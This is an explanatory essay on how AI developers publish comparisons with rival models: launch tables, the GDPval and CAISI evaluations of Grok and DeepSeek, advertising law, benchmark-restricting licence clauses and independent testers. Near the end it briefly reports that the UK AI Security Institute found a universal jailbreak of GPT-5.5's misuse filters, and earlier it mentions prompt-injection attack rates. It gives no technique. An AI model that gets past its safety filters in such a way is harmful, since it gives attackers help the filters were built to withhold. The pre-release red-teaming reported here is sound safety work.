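Limited access hinders safety comparisons more than capability comparisons. To measure what a model could do for a determined attacker, a tester needs a version without filters, which only the model's developer can supply. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened some filters for each other in 2025. Without such an arrangement, a company that sends a rival's model thousands of questions about pathogens will mostly measure the rival's filters, and may lose its account.

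A safety claim can also do a company more harm than a capability claim. A claim to have the best model at mathematics merely goes out of date if a better one comes out a week later. But if a company calls its model the safest and the model then helps someone commit a crime, news reports will probably quote the claim, and it may be quoted in court. Calling a model the safest also reminds customers of dangers they may not have been thinking about.

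This reasoning predicts which safety comparisons companies will make. In the interviews by Reuel and colleagues, developers said offensive output gets intensive testing because business customers worry about their own reputations. Prompt injection also matters to customers, because a customer whose agent leaks its email bears the loss directly. The success rate of attacks is also easy to understand, and Anthropic has repeatedly published rivals' results on prompt injection. Buyers have much less reason to compare models on dangers that fall mostly on strangers, such as help with a biological weapon.

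### Tables in which the rival wins

Companies sometimes publish comparisons that they lose. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals compared the models' work with an expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the expert on just under half the tasks, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5.

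OpenAI was promoting a test that day, and a test is more convincing when its maker's own model doesn't score highest. The benchmark caught on, and in August 2026 xAI's launch table for Grok 4.6 included a version run by Artificial Analysis as one of its ten rows.

That table is a stronger counterexample, because xAI was selling one of the models in it. *The table was honest* (Onyx Digital Intelligence, 2026), a personal blog post, describes expecting cherry-picking but finding that xAI had put the best score in each row in bold, even though seven of the ten belonged to competitors. For competitors' scores, xAI used the best published figure, whether it came from the developer or someone else, which favors the competitors.

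The table also shows how much depends on the choice of rival:

| Rival | Rows Grok 4.6 wins | Ties | Rows it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 1 | 2 |

xAI could have shown Grok with a comfortable lead, using the same accurate numbers, by leaving out the Claude column. It kept the column but left out Claude Opus 5, which had come out in July and was two points ahead of Grok on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

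Publishing these losses did xAI little harm. Five of the seven were by less than 2.5 points, and Grok ran at its "high" setting while the rivals ran at "max". Readers could have looked up most of the rivals' scores anyway. Grok's main selling point was price. Artificial Analysis spent $0.84 per task on Grok 4.6, $1.23 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.34 on Opus 5, so a table in which Grok scores nearly as well as its rivals gives customers a good reason to buy it.

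Elon Musk then described Grok 4.6 as "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost". Onyx Digital Intelligence points out that no ranking that combines those things can be objective, because somebody has to decide how much each one matters. By the next day, a post on X claiming that Grok had crushed GPT-5.6 Sol had 477,000 views. It showed the GDPval row, where Grok led Sol by 25 rating points. If that scale works like LMArena's, Grok would win about 54% of direct comparisons with Sol.

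All ten rows measured capability or usefulness. Companies have also published safety results in which a rival did better, most notably in the joint evaluation by Anthropic and OpenAI, but they rarely do so in a launch post.

### DeepSeek's estimate and the US government's

DeepSeek went further when it released V4 in April 2026, saying the model was three to six months behind the best in the world. Few companies say anything like this about a new product. It was easier for DeepSeek because V4 was cheap, anyone could download it, and the company could still call it the most powerful open model.

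The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated V4 the same month and put the lag at about eight months (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek's statement was therefore more modest than its own benchmark results but more flattering than CAISI's.

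CAISI's scores show where the disagreement comes from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% |
| FrontierScience (expert science problems) | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
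| ARC-AGI-2, restricted set | 46% | 63% |

V4 keeps up on the first six tests and falls behind by 14 to 17 points on the last three. CAISI built two of those three, and two of the three are not public. The scores could mean that DeepSeek trained V4 on material close to the public tests, or that V4 is weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which rules out the trick with the 20 tests, but it still had to decide how much each test should count. It weighted five subject areas equally. Because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had one test each, the three tests on which V4 did badly carry half the weight among these nine. If every test counted equally, those three would carry a third, and the lag would probably look shorter.

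CAISI is also not neutral. The US government's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and it has a role in maintaining American leadership in AI. But it also reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. It began by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA score to make sure it had set the model up correctly.

### What advertising law can reach

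Under the Lanham Act, a US federal law, a company can sue a competitor for false or misleading statements of fact in advertising, but not for "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. Whether a phrase counts as puffery can depend on context. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became a claim of fact once Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought.

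On its own, OpenAI's phrase "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" sounds like puffery. But when it appears at the top of a post that includes a table of alignment tests, a court might treat it as a factual claim based on those tests. A competitor suing over the phrase would then have to show that it mattered to customers.

The individual scores are easier to challenge. When an advertisement says that tests prove something, American courts allow a competitor to win by showing that the tests don't prove it, without having to show that the claim is false. A chart like xAI's for Grok 3, which compared a vote over 64 answers with a single attempt, would be more vulnerable to such a suit than any slogan. But a lawsuit can take years, while a model stays current for months, and a company that sued would also have to defend its own tables.

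The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a complaint from a competitor. It requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and any tests they cite must support the claim. It has also encouraged truthful comparisons with named competitors since 1979, because they help buyers.

The FTC has applied these rules to AI products. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its product had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and was free of racial and gender bias. The accuracy claim is comparative, and the bias claim is close to a safety claim. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test on general writing gave 53%. Both companies settled, so neither case produced a court ruling on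 how to compare AI systems.

Both cases were also simpler than a case about a launch table would be. Workado gave one number for one product, without good evidence. OpenAI's table for Astra has a hundred numbers and seventeen footnotes, and a regulator would have to argue that a true score with a footnote had misled people. The FTC's rules cover misleading omissions, but proving one takes more work than proving that a claim lacks evidence.

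States can bring cases under their own consumer laws. In 2024 Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals. The state alleged that the company's advertised rate of severe hallucinations, less than one in 100,000, was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied this. In 2025 Utah sued Snap, alleging that it misled families about the safety of Snapchat. The complaint also covers Snap's chatbot, My AI. Claims like these are about absolute safety, so a company that had called an unsafe product safe could not defend itself by showing that the product was safer than every competitor's.

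European law deals more directly with the choice of tests. Directive 2006/114/EC allows advertising that identifies a competitor only if the comparison is objective and covers "material, relevant, verifiable and representative" features. A table showing only the eight tests a model won out of 20 could be true, relevant and verifiable but not representative. In a 2006 case between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's highest court ruled that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell readers where to find and check them. National courts can order a company to prove its factual claims.

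The directive applies when an advertisement identifies a competitor, even indirectly. A table with a column for Claude clearly identifies one, but a phrase such as "the world's most aligned model" may not. This gives a company a reason to prefer the vaguer claim, which readers can't check.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Software companies have long used contracts to control comparisons of their products. In the 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published results that made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle then added a licence term banning customers from publishing benchmarks without permission, and other companies copied it. Lawyers still call these terms "DeWitt clauses". In 2003 a New York court barred the antivirus company Network Associates from using a similar clause, in which it told customers that they could not publish reviews or test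 results without its consent.

Amazon's cloud business has used a more open term, which lets customers publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to repeat them and allow Amazon to test their products in return. A similar term would help readers of AI comparisons, because the losing company could rerun the test.

AI developers mostly rely on restrictions that give them some control over what competitors can measure, without forbidding anyone to publish an unfavorable score. Anthropic bans the use of Claude to build competing products, and cited that ban when it cut off OpenAI's access in 2025. OpenAI owns a private set of FrontierMath problems and can decide who else may test models on them.

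### Independent testers and their limits

Outside testing reduces the need for lawsuits. ARC Prize verifies scores by running models itself on unpublished puzzles, so a developer can't just announce a result. This protection is incomplete because, to test a closed model, ARC Prize must send the puzzles to the company's servers. It calls one of its sets "semi-private" for that reason.

Verification also can't stop a developer from making a bad comparison with correct scores. OpenAI put two mismatched ARC-AGI-3 scores in one row of its Astra table, and ARC Prize had measured both. Readers still can't tell from a verified score how many other tests the developer ran. A fixed set of tests that someone else chose in advance, like CAISI's, deals with that problem better than checking the developer's selected results one at a time.

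Independent testers focus on the same subjects as developers. Stanford HAI notes that the best-known public evaluators, including Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena, mostly measure reasoning, programming, mathematics and work with images. Arena's Alignment Index is a recent exception. Official bodies test for dangerous capabilities, but developers decide how much time and access they get.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Within six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filters for any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer, the institute could not verify the final version before the model went on sale.
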